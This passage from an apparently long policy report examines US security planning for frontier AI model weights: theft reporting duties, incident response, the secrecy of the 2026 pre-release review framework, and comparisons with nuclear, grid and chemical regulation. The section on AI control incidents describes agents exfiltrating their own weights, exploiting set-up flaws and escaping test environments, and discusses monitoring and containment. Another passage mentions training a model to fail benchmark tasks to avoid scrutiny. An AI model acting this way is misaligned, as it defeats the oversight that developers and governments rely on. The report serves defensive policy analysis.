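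Sanctions can reach people and companies abroad. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, enacted in January 2023, requires the president to sanction foreigners who knowingly take part in, or benefit from, significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy. Freezing a company's assets or cutting off its suppliers could make it harder to profit from a stolen model, but an intelligence agency that uses the model in secret has much less to lose. The government also has to identify the culprit first, which may take months.

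Promptly warning other developers may do more good than either. The thief may have used a flaw in software that they also run, and they can fix it only if they know about it. Some of the company partnerships under Memorandum 11 could be used to share such warnings.

### The October 2026 guidance on AI control incidents

The newest federal guidance on AI incidents addresses a different danger, incidents caused by the AI system itself. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), published in mid-October, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable AI agents, which are systems that act on their own towards a goal. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) links the guidance to the summer's escapes of AI models from test environments.

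The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules, controls or security measures. A near-miss is an event that stopped short of this but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The actions do not have to involve hacking (an unauthorised payment could qualify) or affect anyone outside the company.

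In a control incident, the AI system causes the harm, while a cybersecurity incident is an attack on a system or its information. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's network without instructions. But if an outsider tricked the agent into doing it, the guidance treats the action as instructed, so it is not a control incident. A spy stealing weights is therefore not a control incident, but an agent copying its own weights to an outside server on its own initiative would be.

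| Stage | What the ten practices ask of a developer |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down undesired activity |
| Recover | 7. Check and strengthen containment before agents resume work |
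| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly |

Under the first practice, agents should have access only to what their task requires, and their network traffic should go to approved destinations through a monitored gateway. Developers should focus particularly on channels through which an agent could copy model weights. They should also expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up, and be able to stop an agent quickly.

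NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to prepare their organisations with drills, independent auditors and a way for outsiders to report problems. In April, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that contractors were misusing its models. The agencies also advise developers to score the severity of incidents, but they leave the scoring method to future work, so two companies could rate the same event differently.

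The agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that developers relied almost entirely on AI for this monitoring in their test environments because of the volume of data, Johnson reported. Under the guidance, executives should hear about the risks and then personally take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. Critics in the debate over outside testing also say that OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR, instead of established security firms.

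NSA (2026) strongly encourages every organisation that uses AI to adopt its practices, but companies have no obligation to adopt any of them, including notifying the government. The document is unlikely to be the guidance that section 6601 requires, since that section concerns theft and sabotage by hostile states. For ordinary break-ins, the agencies refer developers to existing advice such as NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025).

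### Who leads the American response?

Presidential Policy Directive 41, which President Obama issued in July 2016, divides the federal response to a cyber incident among three lead agencies. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, investigates the crime and tries to identify and stop the attacker. The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps the victim protect its systems and finds others at risk. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence coordinates intelligence about the attacker. If the victim is a private company, it remains in charge of its own systems and its communications with customers and the press.

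The NSA writes the security guidance for AI and may know the most about the foreign service behind an attack, but it does not lead any of this work. The company would learn what the NSA knows through the other agencies or through the NSA's own contacts with developers.

Agencies rate incidents on a six-level scale that accompanied the directive. The rating depends on an incident's effect on public health or safety, national security, the economy, foreign relations, civil liberties and public confidence.

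| Level | Name | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |
| 1 | Low | Unlikely to affect these interests |
| 2 | Medium | May affect them |
| 3 | High | Likely to have a demonstrable effect |
| 4 | Severe | Likely to have a significant effect |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to large-scale infrastructure services, the stability of the government or American lives |

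An incident at level 3 or above is "significant", and the agencies can form a Unified Coordination Group to manage it together. The group can include the affected company, but it does not command the company's staff.

The theft of a leading model's weights is hard to place on this scale because nothing stops working, and the harm depends on what the thief does with the model over the following months. Officials could reasonably choose level 2 for an older model whose abilities are already widely available, and level 4 for an unreleased model with exceptional hacking skills. To tell the difference, they would need help from someone who understands the model, which in the first hours would likely be the victim.

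CISA has been revising the plan that puts the directive into practice. Its *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) was a draft for public comment, not the government's final position. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when AI escaping human control should trigger an emergency response.

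### Which thefts must a company report?

The broadest federal reporting duty comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law in March 2022. Covered organisations will have to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. But the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the agency missed a legal deadline in October 2025 and later targets. CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026).

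A theft of weights would probably count as a reportable incident under CISA's 2024 proposal, which covers substantial losses of confidentiality. The proposal applies to most organisations above a certain size in 16 sectors, including information technology. A security executive told Poireault that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply. The final version may differ. The law firm Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) that the final text was not public and that companies could still press for changes to the rule's scope.

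California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers unauthorised access to model weights, or their removal, only where this "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, the developer would not have to report it until somebody was hurt and the developer connected the injury to the theft.

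New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered weight thefts that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, and its definition now appears to require death or injury, as California's does. If so, New York's law also leaves out most thefts by spies.

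| Duty | Who has to report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 | Does theft of weights count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA | Covered critical infrastructure | 72 hours | Awaiting the final rule | Probably, if the rule covers the developer |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | In force | Only if it results in death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | 72 hours | Begins 1 January 2027 | Apparently on the same condition |
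| Defence contract clause | Contractors with sensitive defence information | 72 hours | In force | Only if the break-in affects the covered information or systems |
| Securities rules | Companies with publicly traded shares | Four business days after judging the incident material | In force | If it would matter to investors |

The law summarised in CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* also requires federal civilian agencies to notify CISA of incidents affecting their information, even when a contractor manages it. Further rules would extend a 72-hour reporting duty to federal contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified government information, according to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026). A developer's own weights would not usually be government information, so these duties might apply only if the thief also took government information.

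There is a good case for requiring companies to report the theft of model weights even if no one has been hurt. The government cannot warn other developers or look for the thief unless it knows about the theft, and the company may prefer not to disclose it. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the 2023 breach of its messaging system. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents, although their concern is loss of control rather than theft.

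Companies object to the burden of reporting. Mascellino notes that many comments on the CIRCIA proposal asked for a narrower scope and closer alignment with other reporting rules. Reports also put details of a company's weaknesses in government files, a concern CIRCIA partly addresses by exempting reports from public-records requests and limiting their use against the company that files them. A reporting duty limited to the weights of the most capable models would affect only a handful of companies, so the overall burden would be small.

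### A suspected theft in its first 72 hours

Alder is an imaginary California developer in December 2026. It has no publicly traded shares, but it has a defence contract with the usual reporting clause. Its newest model is one terabyte and is kept in an encrypted store on rented machines.

| Hour | What happens | Duty or choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A monitor finds that 400 gigabytes more than usual have left the store since the previous evening. An automatic rule blocks the connection | Choice. Alder wrote the rule itself |
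| 1 | The log shows that an administrator's account read part of the weights. The administrator says she was asleep. Alder cancels her password | Choice |
| 4 | Engineers save the logs and the memory of the affected machines, and call the cloud provider | Choice, unless the rental contract requires notice |
| 8 | The chief executive halts training and calls the FBI | Choice |
| 20 | Investigators find that the intruder also entered a system with sensitive defence files | Duty. Alder must report to the Defense Department by hour 92 and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days |
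| 30 | Another log shows that the intruder obtained the key to the weights, so the stolen part is readable | Choice to tell the FBI, though the defence report may need updating |
| 48 | The FBI links the intruder to a foreign intelligence service, and agencies rate the incident at level 3 | The agencies decide whether to form a coordination group |
| 60 | Alder warns two competitors that use the same storage software | Choice |
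| 72 | Nobody has been hurt, as far as anyone knows | No duty under California's law, and New York's is not yet in force |

If the intruder had stayed out of the defence files, Alder could have kept the incident secret. If the federal rule had been in force and had covered the company, Alder would have had to report to CISA by about hour 73, because it had good reason to believe from hour 1 that a break-in had occurred.

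Alder had practical reasons to call the FBI anyway. Investigators can demand records from the companies whose servers the intruder used, and may recognise the intruder from earlier cases. CISA also accepts voluntary reports and can protect the information from disclosure. Since 9 November, CISA has asked on its form whether an incident involved an insider, malware, hacking or social engineering (tricking people into giving access), which helps analysts link break-ins at different companies. Reporting the theft would not recover the 400 gigabytes, but the block at hour 0 had kept the other 600 from leaving.

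## What is kept secret, and what does secrecy cost?

The United States keeps secret its intelligence on attackers, its detailed lists of weak points and the hacking test that officials use to decide which AI models to examine early. General security advice is public. The main dispute is over the rules of the pre-release review programme, which the White House completed in August 2026 and has refused to publish.

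### How a plan divides into public and secret parts

Officials withhold different parts of a plan for different reasons. Advice to cap the data that can leave the machines holding a model's weights can be public, because many operators can use it and a competent attacker expects it anyway. A note that one data centre has left its backup connection uncapped would help a thief, so only the people who have to fix the connection should see it. A report that a foreign intelligence service can get round a particular manufacturer's cap might come from a spy inside that service, and publishing it could put the spy's life in danger. The note stops being sensitive once engineers fix the connection, but the report may have to stay secret for decades to protect the spy.

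A 2009 executive order lets officials classify information only if they can describe how its disclosure would be likely to damage national security. Readers must then have a security clearance and need the information for their work. Agencies can also withhold unclassified documents, and American plans for AI give them wide discretion to do so.

| Document | Public part | Classified or unpublished part |
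|---|---|---|
| H.R. 3919 (2025 bill) | General guidelines and best practices | Detailed methods and intelligence assessments |
| Section 6601 (law) | Whatever the NSA's director chooses to release | Anything else in the guidance |
| Memorandum 25 (2024, since replaced) | The memorandum and a framework on rights and risks | An annex on sensitive matters |
| Memorandum 11 (2026) | The memorandum | An annex on sensitive matters |
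| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | The order | The benchmark and threshold (classified by the order), and the voluntary framework (withheld by the White House) |

In Memorandum 11, the White House ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September 2026. The memorandum describes the annex only as addressing "sensitive national security issues" and does not require anyone to announce its completion. Memorandum 25 (White House, 2024) also had a classified annex, which dealt partly with countering adversaries' use of AI.

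Less of the planning is now public, however. Memorandum 25 came with a detailed framework that banned some government uses of AI and set minimum precautions for others. Memorandum 11 came without one, a change the privacy group EPIC criticised in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). But it told officials to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and to prepare standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels". A supplier might therefore be able to read a security requirement but not the method inspectors will use to check it.

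### The framework that the White House did not publish

Executive Order 14409 made the benchmarking process classified but not the voluntary framework, so policymakers and other observers expected to see the framework's details. On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete but would not describe its contents. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes the official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

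The next day, officials briefed companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part in the process would get the details. Officials still told the companies that they would hold a public event to promote the framework later that month, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

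Some of the contents leaked within hours. People briefed on the meetings told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either phrase. During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to release rather than early ones.

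The leaks do not make clear whose access to models would be limited during the review. Axios reported only that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, in which case the limit could stop a company from using its new model internally for up to 30 days. The word could also mean government employees, in which case the limit would be an ordinary precaution against leaks. Readers cannot tell which is correct without the text.

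The White House did not answer Semafor's question about its reasons. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported two defences of the secrecy, one that it protected national security and the other that the framework would probably change as the technology developed. The second is weak because agencies often publish drafts and revise them, as NIST did in July with its draft on data-centre security.

### Who objected, and why

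Smaller developers complained that the largest companies had helped shape rules that others could not read. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its discussions. However, Forlini's sources said some smaller companies attended the August briefing.

The framework exempts open-weight models, but some of their developers were still worried. Nolan reported that they feared customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval, and that some did not know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Others saw an advantage in the exemption, because companies trying to catch up with the leaders would face fewer obstacles. According to Mitchell, officials told the companies that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight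 models, so developers who have never seen the rules might later have to decide whether to follow them.

Five Democratic senators, including Mark Kelly and Mark Warner, sent the administration nine sets of questions in a letter dated 3 August (U.S. Senate, 2026). They asked about the standards and legal authority for restricting a model, whether independent experts could help with the benchmarks, and how a company could contest a decision. They wanted an unclassified reply within 30 days but allowed for a classified annex if necessary, so they did not object to all secrecy. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told reporters that oversight belonged in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

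The senators also argued that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models, but their evidence is weak. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, though share prices move for many reasons. They also cited a company that used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in because American models refused to help. Those refusals were a problem with the models' safeguards, and the letter does not show that government secrecy caused them.

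On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other groups asked President Trump to release the framework. The groups ranged from the progressive Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some portions, but wanted the public to see the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models, and said Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.

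### The lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records, subject to nine exemptions. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, used it to request the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September, naming two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury departments as defendants (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) wrote that neither the public nor Congress had seen the rules, and that in June the Commerce Department had given a leading developer, evidently Anthropic, 90 minutes to comply with its directive.

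The government sent Protect Democracy 132 pages of records in mid-September, but these revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). The group then narrowed its request to the framework's text, the legal authority behind it, the names of the trusted partners, and the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. On 30 October the government refused to release anything more. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

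The government did have to list what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarised the list, which covers 30 records and 60 pages:

| Records | Pages | Official grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and protection for internal advice and presidential communications |
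| A draft executive order from May, cited as the record on legal authority | 7 | Protection for internal advice, legal advice and presidential communications |
| 27 emails and a letter to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

The messages on this list date from 25 June to 17 September, so officials began clearing trusted partners more than a month before they completed the framework. The list describes the partners as having pre-release access to "a covered model", which suggests that officials had treated at least one model as covered.

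The national security exemption protects only information that officials have properly classified. Applying it to the framework seems inconsistent with the White House official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. The exemption could still apply if some passages were classified from the start, or if officials classified the document later. The 2009 order lets them classify a record even after somebody has requested it, provided that a senior official takes part in the decision.

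The other grounds for withholding the framework also look doubtful. The 2015 cybersecurity law protects information about threats and defences that companies share with the government, but officials wrote the framework themselves. The exemption for internal advice generally covers drafts and recommendations, not a finished policy that officials have shown to outside companies. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

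### Which parts need to stay secret?

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test itself. Kestrel, the imaginary model that solved 72 of 100 hacking tasks against a threshold of 60, would avoid the "covered" label if it failed 13 more, and a developer that knew the tasks could train it to fail them. An honest developer could also spoil a public test by accident, because solutions posted online might end up in the training data and raise the model's score.

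The government also has good reason to withhold the names of trusted partners. Each has early access to a powerful model, so a list of them would show foreign intelligence services which organizations to target. The government says it drew the partners from confidential customer lists, which is a second reason to keep the names private.

These arguments do not cover the whole framework, because an attacker gains little from learning which office receives a developer's request, how long officials have to answer, or how a company can dispute the result. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed a similar rule, that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it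 except the key. The NSA can replace test tasks that leak, much as a user replaces a stolen key, so the rest of the process need not depend on secrecy. The comparison works less well for physical defences, because a company cannot quickly rebuild a data centre after somebody publishes its floor plan.

Secrecy also makes defence harder. Suppose a developer has 40 network engineers and two of them hold security clearances. If the NSA sends a classified warning about a flaw in the company's equipment, those two can read it but aren't allowed to tell the other 38 why they have to change a setting. Clearances can take months, and the government normally grants them only to citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. The NSA could send all 40 a less sensitive version, but it might not contain enough detail for them to know what to fix.

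Companies may also decide not to join a voluntary programme if they do not know its terms. Semafor reported this concern in the industry the day after the briefing. Allied governments face similar uncertainty, since Axios could not establish whether any would qualify as trusted partners. Auditors and journalists have not seen the rules, so they cannot check whether officials follow them.

Officials also reportedly told the centre then called CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, responded to these reports in a letter of 26 June (U.S. Senate, 2026). He pointed out that CAISI's published work had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which helped American businesses avoid them. He supported the NSA's role in testing and wanted it and CAISI to work together and publish where possible.

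### Two ways to share sensitive information

American law already has schemes for security information that is too sensitive to publish but that people without security clearances need. Since 1980, for example, the Atomic Energy Act has protected "Safeguards Information", such as a nuclear power plant's detailed security plan, alarm layout or guard arrangements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the plants, may restrict such details if their release would significantly increase the likelihood of theft or sabotage, but it must apply only the minimum restrictions needed.

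Nuclear plant employees can read Safeguards Information without a security clearance, but they need a work-related reason and a background check. The check includes fingerprints, an FBI criminal-records search, and a review of their employment, education and references. Employees must lock the documents away when not in use and encrypt them before sending them over an open network. The rules apply to anyone who holds the information, including people who don't work for a licensed plant, and violators can face fines or prosecution.

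This arrangement would suit detailed guidance on protecting model weights, because the engineers who install the defences could read it. It would be less suitable for intelligence about a foreign service, because a recruit of that service with a clean record could pass the background check. Congress would have to pass a new law, since the commission's powers cover only nuclear materials and facilities. Congress would also need to choose an agency to run the scheme. The protected details would need a narrow definition, because companies might otherwise use the label to hide embarrassing weaknesses from outside researchers.

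CISA's "Protected Critical Infrastructure Information" programme, created by a 2002 law, covers information that companies voluntarily give to the government and do not normally make public, such as an assessment of weak points. If CISA accepts a company's request for protection, officials cannot release the material under public-records laws or use it to regulate the company. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. Trained officials with a need to know can read it, and CISA can use it to issue warnings that do not identify the company.

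AI developers and data-centre operators could probably use this programme now, since the government treats information technology as a critical infrastructure sector. It could help the NSA and CISA compile a national list of weak points without exposing each company's defences. But it generally covers only voluntary submissions, so it would not protect reports that a future law made compulsory. It also does not help an engineer without a security clearance learn what the government knows about an attacker.

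Officials could publish most of the August framework without either scheme. They could release the procedure, keep the test tasks and threshold classified, and put any detailed rules for guarding submitted models under a new scheme like the nuclear one. Until Congress created such a scheme, they could give those rules to participating developers under nondisclosure agreements, as the June order already allows for the models themselves.

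## How does AI security planning compare with the protection of power, nuclear and chemical sites?

American nuclear plants and large electricity companies must follow security rules. Outside inspectors check compliance, and regulators enforce the rules with fines. Chemical sites had similar rules until Congress let them lapse in 2023. Defence contractors must meet security conditions to keep their contracts. A company that trains advanced AI has no comparable duties unless it works for the government. Several methods from the older regimes would suit AI, though they work best for protecting things a thief cannot copy.

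### How the United States designates critical infrastructure

A 2001 law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their "incapacity or destruction" would debilitate national security, the economy, or public health or safety. Presidents have since used this definition to sort American industry into sectors. There are now 16, including energy, dams and financial services. Each sector has a lead agency, called a sector risk management agency, that shares warnings with companies and helps them assess their risks. The Energy Department leads for energy and the Treasury for finance. CISA coordinates the system and leads several sectors.

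Belonging to a sector listed as critical imposes few duties by itself. Banks, for example, must follow security rules written by banking regulators, and those rules would apply even if finance were not listed.

The government has struggled to decide which sites within a sector matter most. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a national database that grew from 160 assets in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks. Officials later judged nominations by four possible consequences of losing the asset: deaths, economic loss, the length of a mass evacuation and harm to national security. By May 2021 the list had shrunk to 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top level. CISA and others still told government auditors that the list was of little use.

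President Biden's National Security Memorandum 22, of April 2024, added a list of "Systemically Important Entities", organisations whose disruption could cause harm that spreads across the country. CISA was to identify them. SecurityWeek's *White House Issues National Security Memorandum for Critical Infrastructure* noted that the memorandum took account of advances in AI, but the memorandum kept the same 16 sectors.

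These tests all measure what would happen if something stopped working, so they suit sabotage much better than theft. Suppose one data centre runs payment systems for several banks, and another only trains an unreleased AI model. If both lost power for a week, the banks' customers might be unable to buy food, while the developer would lose a week of training, so the first would rank far above the second. But a foreign intelligence service might much prefer to break into the second to steal the model, and a successful theft would leave the data centre running normally.

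### Where AI developers and data centres fall

Neither AI nor data centres have their own critical infrastructure sector. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told a House hearing in April 2026 that data centres fall partly under information technology and partly under communications. He wanted Congress to make CISA explain how it divides them between the two sectors. CISA's latest public plan for the communications sector dated from 2015, before large AI data centres existed. Representative Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, complained that the system "does not clearly answer which federal agency is responsible" for the risk, according to ClearanceJobs' *Congress Questions Whether AI Data Centers Should Be Declared Critical Infrastructure* (2026). An AI developer fits most naturally in the information technology sector because it sells a software service.

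The system has changed a good deal since 2025. In March 2025, the Department of Homeland Security ended the legal arrangement that had let companies and officials discuss weaknesses in confidence. A few days later, an executive order called on states and local governments to take more responsibility for preparedness, and the administration put Memorandum 22 under review. Montgomery testified that companies in several sectors cancelled meetings with the government.

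A replacement called ANCHOR-CI began in July 2026. CyberScoop reported that CISA manages it and appoints the members of its councils. According to ExecutiveGov, one type of council is for industries that span several sectors or do not fit the traditional ones. That type would suit AI developers and data-centre operators. CISA's director can also add individual companies to an existing sector, so officials could bring OpenAI or Anthropic into the system without creating a new sector.

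It is less clear that CISA could do much for them. The agency estimated that 40 per cent of positions in its key mission areas were vacant, and the president's 2027 budget proposed cutting its funding by another $707 million. CISA's strategic plan, published in October, mentions AI only briefly, according to Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*.

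### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission ranks the assets a plant must protect by the damage an attacker could do. At a power reactor, the main danger is that damage to the core or spent fuel will release radiation. Each plant identifies its "target sets", the combinations of equipment an attacker would have to disable to cause such damage. If either of two pumps can cool the core, an attacker has to destroy both, so guards can prevent the damage by protecting one. The commission sorts sites that hold material usable in weapons into three categories by quantity. The strictest begins at 2 kilograms of plutonium, or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

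The commission also defines the attacking force that a site must be able to defeat, which it calls the "design basis threat". The public version for reactors describes well-trained attackers who are willing to die, may arrive in several teams, and carry automatic weapons and explosives. They may use vehicle bombs on land or water, attack the plant's computers and have help from an insider. The number of attackers and their exact weapons are withheld from the public as Safeguards Information. A plant must have at least ten armed responders available at all times.

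Under a 1967 rule, the operator of a nuclear plant need not design it to withstand attacks by an "enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. The state is responsible for defending against those attacks. AI security planning, by contrast, focuses mainly on foreign intelligence services, and companies are expected to hold out against them with some government advice.

Even an official description of the attacker can reflect what companies are willing to pay for. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission revised its description of the threat after the attacks of September 2001, its staff dropped some weapons from their draft after the industry objected. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded in 2006 that this created the appearance that the commission had considered what the industry thought it could reasonably defend against, not only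 what terrorists might do.

At least once every three years, the commission tests each plant with a mock attack. Inspectors first study the plant's defences and choose target sets. A trained team then attacks with weapons that fire lasers instead of bullets, while a second shift of guards protects the plant against real attacks. If the team reaches and "destroys" a complete target set, the operator must add temporary protection before the inspectors leave. The plants know the date well in advance, yet in the 1990s an earlier version of these exercises found serious weaknesses at nearly half of the sites tested.

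The commission can fine an operator more than $300,000 a day for each violation and suspend its licence. Some details may be changing, because a May 2025 executive order required the commission to revise its reactor security rules within 18 months and remove unnecessary burdens.

### The power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry-funded non-profit, writes the security standards for the grid. Once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them, they bind the owners and operators of the high-voltage system. A data centre is usually just a customer, so the standards protect its electricity supply only as far as the power companies' equipment.

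Power companies rate their control systems as high, medium or low impact according to how badly their failure or misuse could disrupt the grid within 15 minutes. The largest control centres are rated high. A power station's control system is generally rated medium if it could affect at least 1,500 megawatts of generation, and low if it could not. An owner can lower the rating by giving each generator a separate control system, so that a single break-in affects less than 1,500 megawatts. This saves the owner money and makes the grid safer.

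The nuclear rules define a single attacker to defend against, while the grid standards list measures such as access controls, training and network monitoring. A separate standard for physical security followed an April 2013 attack in which gunmen damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. It requires owners to identify the substations whose loss could cause failures to spread across the grid, have an independent party check the analysis, and assess the threat to each of those sites.

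Regional bodies audit the main grid operators about every three years, and the maximum fine is more than $1.5 million a day for each violation. In 2019 one utility accepted a $10 million penalty for 127 violations. Every two years the industry also holds GridEx, a large voluntary exercise in which companies and agencies work through a simulated attack.

After the president declares a grid emergency, the Secretary of Energy can order operators to take particular measures, according to the Congressional Research Service. None of the AI plans contains such a power. If a foreign intelligence service were copying an AI model, officials could urge the developer to disconnect its servers, but no similar law lets them order it to.

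### Chemical sites

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards ran from 2007 until July 2023. The government listed 322 chemicals and set a threshold quantity for each, at which a site had to report its holdings. The threshold could depend on the type of attack. For chlorine, it was 2,500 pounds if the danger was a release on the site, but 500 pounds if the danger was theft, because a thief could take a small amount to a crowded place.

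More than 40,000 sites reported, and officials placed about 3,200 of them in four risk tiers. Those sites then wrote security plans to meet 18 performance standards. Each standard set a required result, such as detecting an intruder early, and companies chose the fences, cameras or guards to achieve it. Sites in higher tiers had to show stronger protection. The government did not define a single attacker for sites to plan against, but it did check the names of people with access against its terrorist watchlist.

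CISA's inspectors visited the sites, and the agency could fine a company for each day of a violation or order it to stop operating. In the programme's last years, inspectors found at least one security gap in more than a third of their inspections.

The first step depended on companies reporting themselves. In April 2013 a fertiliser store in West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. It held far more ammonium nitrate than the reporting threshold, but Homeland Security did not know about the site because the owner had never reported it. An AI regime that relied on developers to declare their dangerous models would have the same weakness, although a government is much less likely to overlook a frontier developer than a rural warehouse.

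Congress had given the programme an expiry date. The House voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the programme expired. CISA could no longer inspect the sites or check names against the watchlist, and it has since offered chemical companies only a voluntary programme, ChemLock. Federal rules on chemical accidents still applied, but they were not written to stop terrorists.

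### Defence contractors

A company needs a facility clearance before it can handle classified information, and a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it for a particular need. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency then examines its owners, checks its senior managers and looks for foreign control. The clearance has to match the level of the information, which the government has already classified as confidential, secret or top secret by the harm its disclosure could cause. Inspectors return regularly, and a company that loses its clearance also loses its classified work.

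A security clearance protects the government's classified information, so an AI developer could have a cleared office for Pentagon projects and still keep its own most valuable model, which is unclassified, on ordinary commercial servers.

Sensitive but unclassified information has a separate scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which has three levels. Companies must have 15 basic protections at the first level and meet the 110 requirements in a NIST standard at the second. The third level adds 24 requirements meant to protect against skilled state hackers. Depending on the contract, the company assesses itself, hires an outside assessor or undergoes a government inspection.

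The case of MorseCorp, a Massachusetts contractor, shows why outside checks matter. Under the earlier self-assessment rules, the company gave itself a score of 104 out of 110. A consultant later put the true score at −142, on a scale that goes down to −203. In March 2025 MorseCorp agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act that it had misled the government. The act lets the government recover up to three times its losses from a supplier that lies to it.

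The Defense Department planned to require outside assessments for many more contracts from November 2026. The AI security framework under section 1513 is supposed to build on existing schemes such as this one, so the same assessors might eventually check AI suppliers too.

### The regimes side by side

| Regime | How it ranks assets | Attacker to resist | Who inspects | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
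| Nuclear plants | Damage to the reactor or fuel, and quantity of weapons-usable material | A defined armed force with possible inside help, excluding foreign states | Nuclear Regulatory Commission, with mock attacks every three years | Daily fines, suspension of the licence |
| Power grid | High, medium or low impact on the grid | No single defined attacker | Regional reliability bodies | Daily fines |
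| Chemical sites (until July 2023) | Four tiers, based on the chemical, quantity and type of attack | Terrorists, with no fixed strength | CISA | Daily fines, closure |
| Defence contractors | Classification of the information, or certification level | Foreign spies and hackers, with skilled state hackers at the top level | Defense Department agencies and private assessors | Loss of contracts, repayment of up to three times the loss |
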